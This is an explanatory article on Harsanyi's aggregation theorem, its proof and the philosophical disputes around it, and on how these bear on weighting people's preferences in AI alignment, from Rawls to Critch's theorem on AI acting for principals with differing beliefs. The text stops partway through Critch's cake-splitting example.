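# John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem and its use in AI value alignment

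## Harsanyi's theorem and what it proves

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is a result in welfare economics, the study of whether a society as a whole is better or worse off. It applies to a group that has to choose on its members' behalf without knowing for certain how the choice will turn out. Suppose every member chooses consistently under risk, the group does too, and the group never goes against a preference or indifference that all its members share. Then the group must act as though it multiplied each member's utility by a fixed number and added up the results. The "group" can be a family, a state or a machine. *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) lists an AI agent acting for a collection of humans as one possible application. People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, use the theorem to argue about what such an agent should maximise.

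John Harsanyi (1920–2000), an economist born in Budapest, taught at the University of California, Berkeley from 1964 until he retired in 1990. His 1953 and 1955 papers on welfare economics defend utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. He is better known for his 1967 and 1968 articles on games of incomplete information, in which players have different information about the game. For that work he shared the 1994 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences with John Nash and Reinhard Selten.

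### Lotteries and VNM utility

In this literature, a lottery is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. Leaving home without an umbrella is a lottery between getting wet and staying dry. A guaranteed outcome also counts as a lottery, one in which that outcome has a probability of one.

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences between lotteries satisfy a few axioms, one can assign numbers to the outcomes so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. These numbers are the person's VNM utility. Three of the axioms are fairly simple: the person can compare any two lotteries, her preferences are not circular, and if she ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.

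The remaining axiom, independence, matters most for what follows. It requires that a preference between two lotteries stay the same when each is mixed with a third lottery in the same proportion. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee and must order before a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, she will get water whatever she ordered. She should still order tea, because her order makes a difference only if the coin lands tails, and in that case she prefers tea.

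*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) builds a utility scale from a person's preferences over fruit. She likes bananas best and coconuts least, so bananas get 1 and coconuts get 0. If she is indifferent between a strawberry for sure and an 80% chance of a banana (with a coconut otherwise), strawberries get 0.8. If apples get 0.4 by the same test, a coin flip between a strawberry and an apple is as good to her as a 60% chance of a banana, so the coin flip gets 0.6, the average of 0.8 and 0.4. The expected-value rule comes from replacing each fruit with its equivalent gamble and adding up the chances of a banana.

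Bananas and coconuts were arbitrary endpoints. Choosing others would stretch and shift all the numbers together, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. VNM utility therefore has no natural zero or unit, so it makes no sense to call one outcome "twice as good" as another on this scale. But it does make sense to compare the steps between outcomes. For this person, the step from coconut to strawberry is four times the step from strawberry to banana, whichever endpoints one picks. The construction gives no way to compare her steps with anyone else's.

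### The theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, started from three premises. Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the VNM axioms. The group's preferences satisfy them as well. And the group obeys the Pareto condition, which means that it goes along with any preference or indifference that all its members share. From these he concluded that

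group utility = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ,

where U₁ to Uₙ are the members' VNM utilities and w₁ to wₙ are fixed weights. (A constant may come on top, but it affects no choice.) He did not identify the weights, as Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, observe. He also took for granted that everyone attaches the same probabilities to the same outcomes.

The sign of the weights depends on which form of the Pareto condition is assumed. Harsanyi's 1955 proof used only the indifference form, which requires the group to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. d'Aspremont and Mongin, in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, point out that this allows weights of zero or less, so a group could ignore a member, or work against her, and still meet all the premises. Hänni gives the extreme case of a group whose utility is minus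 the sum of everyone's utilities. The strong Pareto condition fixes this by requiring the group to strictly prefer one lottery to another if everyone finds it at least as good and at least one person strictly prefers it. With that premise, the weights can always be chosen so that all are positive. Hänni also proves that if the group only has to find one lottery at least as good as another whenever every member does, the weights can be chosen so that none is negative.

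An example shows what the theorem excludes. An AI acts for two people and faces three possible outcomes, X, Y and Z. It scores each outcome by the utility of whoever is worst off, and each lottery by the average score of its outcomes.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Worst-off score | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10w₁ |
| Y | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10w₂ |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4w₁ + 4w₂ |
| Fair coin flip between X and Y | 5 (expected) | 5 (expected) | 0 | 5w₁ + 5w₂ |

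The AI scores Z at 4 and the coin flip at 0, because someone ends up with nothing whichever way the coin lands, so it picks Z. But the flip gives each person an expected utility of 5, so both prefer it, and the AI has overruled a preference shared by everyone it works for. An AI that maximises a weighted sum with positive weights cannot make this mistake, since 5w₁ + 5w₂ is always more than 4w₁ + 4w₂.

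The word "positive" is needed here because, on these three outcomes, the worst-off score happens to equal 20 − 2U₁ − 2U₂, which is 0 for X, 0 for Y and 4 for Z. The AI was therefore maximising a weighted sum, with a weight of −2 on each person, and the indifference form of the Pareto condition would not have ruled this out. If a fourth outcome gives each person exactly 5, the indifference form is enough to rule out the AI's scoring, because both people are indifferent between that outcome and the coin flip, while the AI scores them 5 and 0.

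One possible fix is for the AI to score each option by the lower of the two people's *expected* utilities. The coin flip then scores 5 and beats Z, as both people want. But the AI now violates the independence axiom. It is indifferent between X and Y because both score 0, so the axiom requires it to remain indifferent when each is mixed half-and-half with Y. Mixing X with Y produces the coin flip, which scores 5, while mixing Y with itself produces Y, which scores 0. Some critics hold that fairness justifies this violation. They reject one of Harsanyi's premises, but his reasoning from those premises remains valid.

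### The proof

Write Uᵢ(p) for person i's expected utility from a lottery p, and G(p) for the group's.

1. Take two lotteries that give every person the same expected utility. Everyone is indifferent between them, so by the Pareto condition the group is indifferent too. Whoever knows the list U₁(p), …, Uₙ(p) therefore has everything needed to work out G(p). In symbols, G(p) = F(U₁(p), …, Uₙ(p)) for some function F.
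2. Expected utility is linear in probabilities. If a coin decides between lotteries p and q, each person's expected utility from the coin toss is the average of her expected utilities from p and q. A biased coin gives a weighted average. The same holds for G, because the group satisfies the VNM axioms as well.
3. So F has a special property: its value at an average of two lists is the average of its values at those lists. Only a linear function (plus a constant) behaves like this, and a linear function of U₁, …, Uₙ is a weighted sum.

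The last step can be checked by hand for two people. Let the zero points be chosen so that F(0, 0) = 0, and let the weights be w₁ = F(1, 0) and w₂ = F(0, 1). Mixing (1, 0) with (0, 0) shows that F(a, 0) = aw₁ for any a between 0 and 1, and likewise F(0, b) = bw₂. One coin flip is between (a, b) and (0, 0), so the two people do well together or badly together. Another is between (a, 0) and (0, b), so exactly one of them does well. Each person faces the same odds in both flips and is indifferent between them, so the group must be indifferent too. The group's expected utility is ½F(a, b) from the first flip and ½(aw₁ + bw₂) from the second, so F(a, b) = aw₁ + bw₂.

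This check relies on an assumption missing from the premises: that outcomes such as (1, 0) and (0, 1) exist, so one person's lot can change while the other's stays the same. Harsanyi's 1955 proof had the same gap. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, the philosopher Michael Resnik first pointed it out in 1983, and Harsanyi stated the assumption openly only in 1992. They think it is harmless in ethics, where one may consider any logically possible case. It is less safe for an AI choosing one policy for a whole city, because many public decisions affect everyone at once. Later proofs don't need the assumption, including a geometrical one in Border's *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1985) and a simpler one that the economist Peter Hammond published in 1992.

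Hänni adapts Hammond's proof to a finite set of outcomes. The group's utilities for all the outcomes form a list of numbers, or vector, and so do each person's. The proof also uses a vector of ones. The group's vector can be split into a combination of these other vectors and a remainder, r, that is at right angles to all of them. Suppose we start with a lottery that gives each outcome the same probability, then add a tiny multiple of r to the probabilities. They still add up to one because r is at right angles to the vector of ones, and nobody's expected utility changes because r is at right angles to each person's vector. Everyone is therefore indifferent to the change, so the group must be too. But the change raises the group's expected utility in proportion to the squared length of r, so r must be zero. This means that the group's utility is a combination of the members' utilities.

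Without the extra assumption, the weights may no longer be unique. If a third person's utility always equals the sum of the other two, then U₁ + U₂ + U₃ and 3U₁ + 3U₂ − U₃ are the same function, and we cannot tell from the group's choices whether it favours or opposes the third person. In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) use a case of this kind to show that under strong Pareto some weights can still be negative, although a set of positive weights also always exists.

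The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz questions the proof in a 2022 post, *Harsanyi's trick*, by applying the same reasoning to package holidays. He supposes that the value of a holiday depends only on its distance and length, and that a lottery between two holidays has their average distance and average length. If value also follows the expectation rule, it has to be a linear function of distance and length. That is absurd, since one could just as well have measured distance on a logarithmic scale. The comparison is instructive, but nobody's preferences fix the scale for distance, whereas each person's own preferences between lotteries fix the scale of her VNM utility (apart from its zero and unit). Schwarz is still right that the premises are strong because Harsanyi applied the Pareto condition to lotteries. A Pareto condition limited to outcomes that are certain would be much weaker. Anyone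 who wants to avoid the weighted sum has to reject the condition for lotteries or give up one of the VNM axioms.

### Utility and well-being

Harsanyi thought he had supplied a missing argument for utilitarianism. Bentham had told his readers to sum the good and bad effects of an act on each person. Greaves (2017) notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that neither Bentham nor Mill gave a reason for summing in particular. Whether the theorem provides one depends on what the U's in the formula measure.

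The economist Amartya Sen denied that the U's measure well-being, or how good things are for each person, which is what utilitarians add up. The U's describe how people choose between lotteries. In passages that Fleurbaey and Mongin quote, Sen wrote that the theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such", and that it has "no independent concept of individual utilities" that could be added up to give social welfare.

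Suppose that well-being has its own scale and that two people each have a VNM utility equal to the square root of their well-being. Compare an outcome in which each has 5 units of well-being with one in which one person has 10 and the other has none. Total well-being is 10 in both, so a utilitarian is indifferent. The sum of VNM utilities is about 4.5 for the equal outcome and 3.2 for the unequal one, so a group that satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises with equal weights would choose the equal outcome. The group would be following prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more the worse off the person who receives it. Sen is therefore right, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk concede, that without a further premise connecting utility to well-being, the theorem supports prioritarianism as much as utilitarianism.

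They add that the theorem still has substantial content. In the square-root case, each person would also prefer 5 units for sure to a coin flip between 10 units and nothing. Together with impartiality between people, the theorem forces the group's dislike of inequality to match its members' dislike of risk, though many people would have thought these were separate questions.

Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, makes the related argument that the "sum" in the group's formula is an artefact of notation. The VNM axioms concern only which lottery a person prefers, and many sets of numbers can record the same preferences. If every person's expected utility is squared (assuming the numbers are positive), nobody's ranking of lotteries changes, but the group's formula becomes a weighted sum of square roots. This is correct about the formula, but the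 choices it rules out are the same in any notation. The AI that chose Z over the coin flip went against what both people wanted, whichever numbers are used to record their preferences.

Fleurbaey and Mongin try to close Sen's gap mathematically. They imagine a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being, measured on a scale defined without reference to risk. They assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries while satisfying the VNM axioms and the Pareto condition. Two additive formulas then represent the utilitarian's ranking of riskless outcomes, one in well-being and one in VNM utility. On a rich enough set of outcomes, both can hold only if each person's well-being is a VNM utility for that person.

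The argument depends mainly on the extension assumption, as the square-root case shows. A utilitarian is indifferent between (10, 0) and (0, 10). Independence then requires her to be indifferent between either outcome and a coin flip between the two. But each of the two people finds that flip exactly as good as 2.5 units for sure, so the Pareto condition requires her to rank it equal to (2.5, 2.5), which has half the total well-being. She cannot meet both requirements, so the assumption fails in just the kind of case that worried Sen. Fleurbaey and Mongin answer that they know of no utilitarian theorist who would reject the assumption, but even if that is so, a prioritarian has no reason to accept it.

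Greaves instead questions whether there was ever a gap to close. Her example is a team that has to store cube-shaped packages. Everyone understands what it means for one package to be bigger than another, but if someone asks whether a package "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide, the question has no answer until they specify whether they mean twice the side length, face area or volume. Greaves suggests that "well-being", at least before the 1940s, was similarly vague. People knew roughly which lives were better than which, but had no exact scale for how much better. If so, Harsanyi made a vague word precise rather than confusing VNM utility with some other quantity, and utilitarianism, in weighted form, came out true on that reading. On this view, Sen's complaint that Harsanyi had missed the real scale is, in Greaves's phrase, "a semantic storm in a teacup".

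Greaves's case rests on the weakness of the rival scales. One could count the smallest differences in happiness between two states, or read well-being off the firing rate of some type of neuron. Both assume that well-being is only happiness, and Greaves sees no reason why either count should track how much a change matters to a person. VNM utility at least comes from judgements about which risks are worth taking for which gains. She presents her conclusion as tentative, and says that the critics would be right if "well-being" did pick out some other definite scale.

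Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe a better rival than the ones Greaves examines at length. Their method, which goes back to the 1930s, ranks changes as well as outcomes. For example, moving from hunger to comfort is a bigger improvement than moving from comfort to luxury. If such rankings are orderly enough, they yield a numerical scale without referring to risk or assuming that only happiness counts. People do make judgements of this sort, and Greaves treats it as a platitude that a hundred dollars does more for someone who is very poor. She can still reply that these judgements are too rough to single out one scale, because we can judge that the extra money matters more to the poor person without judging whether it matters three times as much or ten. That reply seems plausible as an account of ordinary speech, and it leaves Sen without the exact scale that his objection needs.

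However, if the word was vague, Harsanyi's way of making it precise is one of several. A scale on which VNM utility is the square root of well-being departs no further from ordinary usage, and on that scale the same theorem supports prioritarianism. Greaves shows that Harsanyi may call his conclusion utilitarian, but she gives prioritarians no reason to change their minds, because they and Harsanyi can describe the same ranking of lotteries in different words.

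How much the dispute matters to an AI designer depends on what she measures. If she estimates people's VNM utilities from their choices under risk, she can apply the theorem without deciding what well-being is. But she cannot simply add up scores from a separate measure, such as a happiness survey, because she first has to find out how people would choose between gambles over those scores.

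## How much each person should count

Harsanyi's theorem requires a group to maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities but does not fix the weights. Suppose an AI has to choose between X and Y for Ann and Ben. Ann's utility is 10 for X and 0 for Y, and Ben's is 0 for X and 4 for Y. With equal weights, X wins by 10 to 4. But the unit of a VNM scale is arbitrary, so we can triple Ben's numbers without changing his preferences, and then Y wins by 12 to 10. The instruction to count everyone equally is therefore incomplete until someone decides how a unit of Ann's utility compares with a unit of Ben's. That decision requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person gains more from a change than another loses.

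A group that satisfies the theorem's premises acts as if it had compared its members' utilities, even if it refuses to make the comparison. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite Harsanyi's analogy to a consistent gambler, who acts as if he had assigned probabilities to events even if he never thought about them. An AI that chooses between X and Y trades Ann's gains against Ben's at some rate, whether or not its designers chose that rate.

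### The impartial observer

Harsanyi had already suggested a route to equal weights in 1953, and he developed it in the 1955 paper. Imagine an observer who must choose between two societies without knowing which of the n members she will be. She has the same chance, 1/n, of taking anyone's place, and she would take on that person's tastes along with their circumstances. If she maximises expected utility, she ranks each society by

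(U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n,

which is its average utility. As long as the population is fixed, ranking by the average is the same as ranking by the sum.

Harsanyi's essay *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977) explains why he thought the moral point of view meant judging a society as if one had an equal chance of landing in any social position. A millionaire who prefers capitalism because it made him a millionaire is expressing a personal preference. If he would still prefer it given those odds, he is making a moral judgement.

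The equal weights come entirely from the equal chances. An observer with a two-thirds chance of being Ann and a one-third chance of being Ben would give Ann twice the weight. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, offers two reasons for making the chances equal. One is the principle of indifference, under which people with no information should treat all possibilities as equally likely. The other is a moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same weight from the start. If the chances are equal because of the moral principle, the thought experiment illustrates equal weighting but doesn't prove it. The observer also needs a common unit to average Ann's 10 with Ben's 4.

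Even if people's levels of well-being can be compared, treating them equally may be impossible. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk define impartiality as the principle that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Suppose Ben's VNM utility equals his well-being, while Ann's, because she is more cautious, equals the square root of her well-being. If one of them has 9 units of well-being and the other has 1, it should not matter who has which, so Ann's weight must be four times Ben's. But if the levels are 16 and 4, her weight must be six times his, so no fixed weights work in both cases. Harsanyi's premises are compatible with this kind of impartiality only if everyone has the same attitude to risks in well-being, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call incredible.

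### Rawls and the worst-off position

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls put his choosers in almost the same situation, behind a "veil of ignorance," but reached a very different conclusion. His choosers do not assign probabilities to the positions they might occupy. They follow the maximin rule, which selects the option with the best worst outcome, so they judge a society by how its worst-off members fare.

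Harsanyi's 1975 reply starts with someone in New York who can keep a dull, badly paid job or fly to Chicago for an excellent one. The worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash, so under maximin she should stay, however safe the flight and however good the job. In his medical example, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Under Rawls's rule, the cancer patient should get the drug because he is worse off, which Harsanyi thinks is plainly wrong. The example is a strong objection to giving the worst-off absolute priority, but a much weaker one to the prioritarian view that gains to the worse-off merely matter more, since a large enough gain to the healthier patient can still outweigh them.

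Rawls also objected to using probabilities that rest on no evidence. Harsanyi answers that people cannot avoid them. If someone offers you a free bet that pays $100 and lets you choose whether to bet on a candidate winning or losing, your choice shows that you treat the result you bet on as at least 50% likely. By the same reasoning, a person who follows maximin behind the veil acts as if she were almost certain to end up worst off, and Harsanyi sees no justification for that.

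Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree more about moral ideals than about decision theory. In his account, Rawls's set-up expresses autonomy and reciprocity between people who must reach an agreement, while Harsanyi's expresses impersonality. Harsanyi's own moral defence of equal chances fits this reading. If the probabilities represent a view about how much people matter, proving that rational people use probabilities cannot show that the view is right.

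The philosopher Lara Buchak takes a position between the two in *Taking Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017). On her theory of rational choice, a person may give the worse outcomes of a gamble more weight than their probabilities alone would. She adds that when we choose for someone without knowing how much risk they would accept, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Behind the veil, this means that everyone's interests count, but those of the relatively worse off count for more.

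In one simple version of Buchak's theory, the chooser squares the probability of doing better than the worst outcome. Suppose she has an equal chance of being either of two people, who could get utilities of 10 and 0, or 4 each. The unequal option is worth 0 + ¼ × 10 = 2.5, so she picks equality, as Rawls would. If the unequal option gives 10 and 3 instead, it is worth 3 + ¼ × 7 = 4.75, and she picks it, although Rawls would not. Harsanyi's observer picks the unequal option both times. Buchak's chooser violates the independence axiom, so an AI that copied her would not maximise a weighted sum with fixed weights.

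Her argument depends on whether choosing for a society is like choosing for a stranger, on whose behalf we should be cautious. A doctor treating an unconscious patient has good reason to be careful, because that patient alone bears the loss if the treatment goes badly. In a society, some people will certainly get the good positions and others the bad ones. A defender of Harsanyi can say that the choice is therefore between gains to some people and losses to others, with no gamble to be cautious about.

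### What people choose behind the veil

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, tested how people choose principles for an AI. In five online studies, 2,508 participants each joined a group of four that harvested trees for a cash bonus. The other three members were bots, which the researchers disclosed only in the fourth study. Some fields had far more trees than others, and an AI assistant could help with the harvest. Participants chose whether the assistant should help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the best fields. Some chose before they knew which field was theirs, and a control group chose afterwards.

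In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were 9.3 times as high behind the veil as in the control group (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 37.6). In two larger preregistered studies, the ratios were 2.6 and 2.2. The ratio was 4.5 in the fourth study, even though participants knew they would be helping bots. In the fifth, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the rules with "Principle A" and "Principle B", and found no significant effect.

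The researchers then assigned people new fields and asked whether they would choose the same rule again. In the second study, among participants who had chosen to help the disadvantaged and now stood to lose by it, 66% of the veil group kept their choice, compared with 30% of the control group. Among those who had chosen the largest harvest and now stood to lose by it, only a minority in each group kept their choice (29% and 33%).

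Weidinger and colleagues present the experiment as a test of Rawls's prediction against Harsanyi's. The results count against the idea that people behind a veil simply maximise their expected bonus, but they don't show people reasoning as Rawls described. In the first study, mentioning fairness when explaining a choice accounted for 51% of the variation in choices, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. Rawls's and Harsanyi's choosers both start from self-interest, but these participants seem to have brought a view about fairness with them. Some of their appeal to fairness may be rationalisation, since they wrote their explanations after choosing and seeing the result. The failure with neutral labels also suggests that the words "most disadvantaged" had some influence.

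A study that offers only two rules may also miss the one people like best. Frohlich and Oppenheimer asked 34 groups of five students to consider four principles for distributing income, including one that maximises average income while guaranteeing a minimum. Weidinger and colleagues report that this earlier work found support for such mixed principles, and suggest offering them in future studies of AI. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) adapts the experiment to groups of AI agents. This can show which norms the agents settle on, but it does not replace asking the people an AI would serve.

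### Comparing one person's gains with another's

Harsanyi's observer compares people by imagining herself in their circumstances and with their tastes. If she hates fish and has to judge a fish-heavy menu for a student dormitory, she should go by how much the students like fish. Harsanyi thought this turned a comparison between two people's utilities into a comparison between her own present utility and the utility she would have with the other person's position, biology and life history.

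His dictionary entry *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, reissued in 2008, writes this as V(A, R), where A is a person's position and R is a list of the traits that shape her tastes. He assumes that the same psychological laws govern everyone, so V is the same for everyone. He expects people to misjudge V sometimes, especially across cultures, and doubts that an outsider can always tell how much the admirers of some esoteric abstract art really enjoy it. But he thinks few moral or political decisions depend on such hard cases.

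But laws that only predict choices do not fix the units of V. If we triple V for everyone with Ben's traits, we still predict all of Ben's choices correctly. In the 1977 essay Harsanyi fills this gap with a "similarity postulate", which says that once we have allowed for differences in taste, upbringing and so on, we should assume that other people's reactions are much like our own. He admits that no observation could confirm this directly, but replies that the same is true of the belief that other people have feelings at all, and that it is illogical to accept one and reject the other. This argument goes too far, because one can be sure that Ben enjoys his dinner and unsure how much. The postulate is still a sensible default for comparing how much two humans enjoy dinner, but it gets weaker as the minds being compared become less alike.

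### Scaling rules

A designer could instead adopt a formula that puts everyone on the same scale without comparing how strongly different people feel. Suppose a town can build a library, a pool or a park. Ann wants the library and is indifferent between the other two. Ben likes the pool best and the library least, with the park halfway between. An equal-range rule gives each person's best option a score of 1 and their worst a score of 0. An equal-variance rule gives each person's scores the same statistical spread around their average.

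| | Ann | Ben | Sum, equal range | Sum, equal variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.12 |
| Pool | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.45 |
| Park | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.22 |

The library and the pool tie when Ann's and Ben's scores are scaled to have equal ranges, but the pool wins when they are scaled to have equal variances. Ben's middling score for the park makes his scores less spread out than Ann's, so equalizing the variances scales his up more.

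In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord defend equal variance as the most plausible way of giving everyone an equal say. They also apply it to weighing moral theories when one is unsure which is right. The rule has the practical advantage of penalising some kinds of exaggeration. If Ben pretends to dislike the park as much as the library, his scores become as spread out as Ann's, and the pool falls back into a tie. But the result depends on how one counts the options. If the town lists the pool four times, changing only the colour of the tiles, which nobody cares about, the library wins by 2.68 to 2.62.

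Peitler and Schlag derive equal ranges from axioms that rule out this last problem. They keep the VNM axioms and the strong Pareto condition, and require that the group's ranking not depend on who holds which preferences. Removing an option must also leave the ranking of the others unchanged if each person is indifferent between it and some lottery over those that remain. The extra pools meet that condition, so they cannot affect the ranking of the other options. If the group must also ignore preferences about anything outside the menu of feasible options, the only rule left is to scale each person's utilities to a range of 1 over that menu and add them up.

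Scoring each person's utility from 0 to 1 over only the available options can give very bad results, as an example that Peitler and Schlag take from Pearce shows. Four kindergarten children would each get 1,001 toys under plan x and 1,000 under plan y. A fifth child dies under x and is cured under y. If x and y are the only options, each child's preferred plan scores 1 and the other scores 0, so x wins by four to one. Peitler and Schlag's second theorem avoids this by setting the ranges over all possible outcomes. Each child's range then includes their own death, so one extra toy counts for almost nothing and y wins.

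Someone then has to decide which options count as possible, and that decision affects the weights. Suppose the town adds a waste incinerator to its list. Ann likes it exactly as much as the pool, while Ben thinks it is as far below the library as the library is below the pool. Nobody would build it, but it doubles Ben's range, which halves the difference between his scores for the library and the pool. The library now beats the pool by 1.5 to 1. Harsanyi never relied on such rules. In 1975 he called the equal-range method "highly artificial" and said that Rawls's criticisms of it did not apply to his own account. His method relies on uncertain judgements about other people's minds, so it lacks the exactness of an equal-range rule.

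### Malicious preferences

In the 1977 essay, Harsanyi excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice from social utility because, he argues, goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt another. This exclusion conflicts with the Pareto condition if that condition applies to people's actual preferences. Suppose two feuding neighbours would each lose 1 unit of utility if their own garden were wrecked and gain 2 from seeing the other's wrecked. Each would gain 1 overall if both gardens were wrecked, so both prefer that outcome. An AI that excludes the malicious pleasure would count only the total loss of 2 and leave the gardens alone, against both neighbours' preferences.

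The theorem still holds if every premise is about the cleaned-up preferences. But the Pareto condition loses some of its appeal, because it no longer means giving people what they all want. It also becomes harder to apply, since the AI has to work out what the neighbours would want if they were not feuding. Harsanyi conceded that he knew of no clear criterion for separating legitimate interests from illegitimate ones.

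The computer scientist Stuart Russell discusses this exclusion in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about building AI that serves human preferences. He represents a person's happiness as her own well-being plus some multiple of other people's. A sadist has a negative multiple. Russell is sympathetic to Harsanyi's proposal to give such negative concern no weight, but he points out that envy and pride have the same mathematical effect. If Ben's satisfaction depends partly on how far he is ahead of Ann, he gains when she loses, even if he bears her no ill will. An AI that ignored every preference of this form would exclude sadism, but also much of the ordinary wish for status and success.

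### Digital minds

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss a different hard case, possible digital minds that would get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. These "super-beneficiaries" might run much faster than a brain, need fewer resources to stay alive or have more intense experiences. If one of them gains 1,000 units from resources that would give a human 1, an AI that maximises the sum on a common scale gives it the resources. The AI keeps doing so until the human's need is a thousand times more urgent than at the start. Harsanyi's similarity postulate is little help in checking the figure of 1,000, because it relies on a psychology that humans share but software may not.

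If everyone's utilities are scaled so that their best option scores 1 and their worst scores 0, a digital mind gets no extra weight for having more intense experiences. But software is easy to copy. If 999 copies want one thing and one human wants the opposite, the copies win by 999 to 1. A designer could count all the copies as one individual, but she would then need a reason not to count a thousand humans who happen to agree as one individual too.

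Shulman and Bostrom suggest that either side may have to give up very little in a compromise. If digital minds make the world vastly richer, humans might get most of what they want from 0.01% of its resources, with the rest going to the super-beneficiaries. An AI that strictly maximised the full sum could still reject this split if the last 0.01% would do more good for the super-beneficiaries than for humans.

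## People with different beliefs and Critch's shifting weights

Harsanyi's assumption that everyone agrees on the probabilities is reasonable for a coin flip but not for a new tax or a peace treaty, where people disagree about the odds as well as about what they want. In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995), the French economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin studied groups whose members each maximise expected utility using their own probabilities. He proved that such a group generally cannot do the same, with one set of probabilities and one utility function, and still obey the Pareto condition, unless it copies one of its members.

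A small example shows why. Alice is 90% sure that a cake, still in its box, is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. Suppose the group compares two options for Alice: 9 units of utility for certain, or 10 units if the cake is red. Bob's utility is the same either way. Alice and Bob are both indifferent between the options, so the group must be too. If Alice's utility has any weight, the group must put the probability of red at 90%. But the same comparison for Bob, with 10 units if the cake is green, forces the group to put the probability of green at 90% if his utility has any weight. The group cannot do both, so it has to give Alice or Bob a weight of zero.

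The strong Pareto condition requires positive weights, so the group cannot satisfy it. Mongin found exceptions when the members' probabilities or utilities coincide, or are so closely related that no choice isolates one person as these two do.

Letting people be vague about their probabilities helps only a little. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura, 2025) allows each person, and the group, to regard many probabilities as plausible to different degrees. The group must still ignore someone unless there is at least one probability that everyone finds most plausible. If Alice finds 60% most plausible and 61% almost as plausible, and Bob finds the reverse, one of them gets a weight of zero.

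### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

Mongin thought the Pareto condition was at fault. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) describes a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Half of them dislike their traditional way of life and expect the bridge to sweep it away. The other half want to keep it, and expect the bridge to leave it alone and bring a little convenience. Mongin calls this "spurious unanimity", and argues that it gives an international organisation no reason to pay for the bridge, because the organisation's reasons have to come from the people's reasons, which contradict each other.

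*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a political example. Supporters and opponents of an amendment may both back a two-thirds voting rule, because each side believes more than two-thirds of voters support it.

Mongin goes further and claims that unanimity can be spurious even when nobody is uncertain. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and also make the poor more comfortable. One group welcomes the first effect enough to accept the second, and the other group does the reverse. Mongin would disregard their agreement too. If he is right, Harsanyi's theorem faces a problem even when people share all their probabilities. But this case is much less convincing, because both groups will get what they expect and be glad of it on balance, whereas in the original story at least one group will be disappointed. The agreement in that story seems to be discredited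 because somebody is wrong about the facts, rather than because people have different reasons.

### Common priors

Harsanyi's later work suggests that such disagreements should be rarer than they seem. His 1967–68 theory of games of incomplete information usually assumes a common prior, meaning that all players start from the same probabilities and come to differ only because they receive different information.

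In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that people with a common prior cannot agree to disagree. If their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge (each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on), those probabilities must be equal. Mongin uses an urn example to show how talking can bring this about. One in ten balls in the urn is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Both draw white. They are then asked how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Each thinks the other probably drew black, so each answers 10%. Once they hear each other's answers, each can infer that the other also drew white, and both move to 100%.

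Ideal reasoners who still disagree after sharing all their probabilities must have started from different priors. Real people can also keep disagreeing because they reason badly or doubt each other's honesty.

### Critch's theorem

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) consider an AI whose principals (the people, companies or states it acts for) disagree in this lasting way. Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a first version of the result in January 2017.

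In their example, Alice and Bob share a robot that will open the box and divide the cake. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30, and neither cares about its colour. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. Suppose it instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice is 90% sure the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure it is green, so each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy and prefers it to the split.

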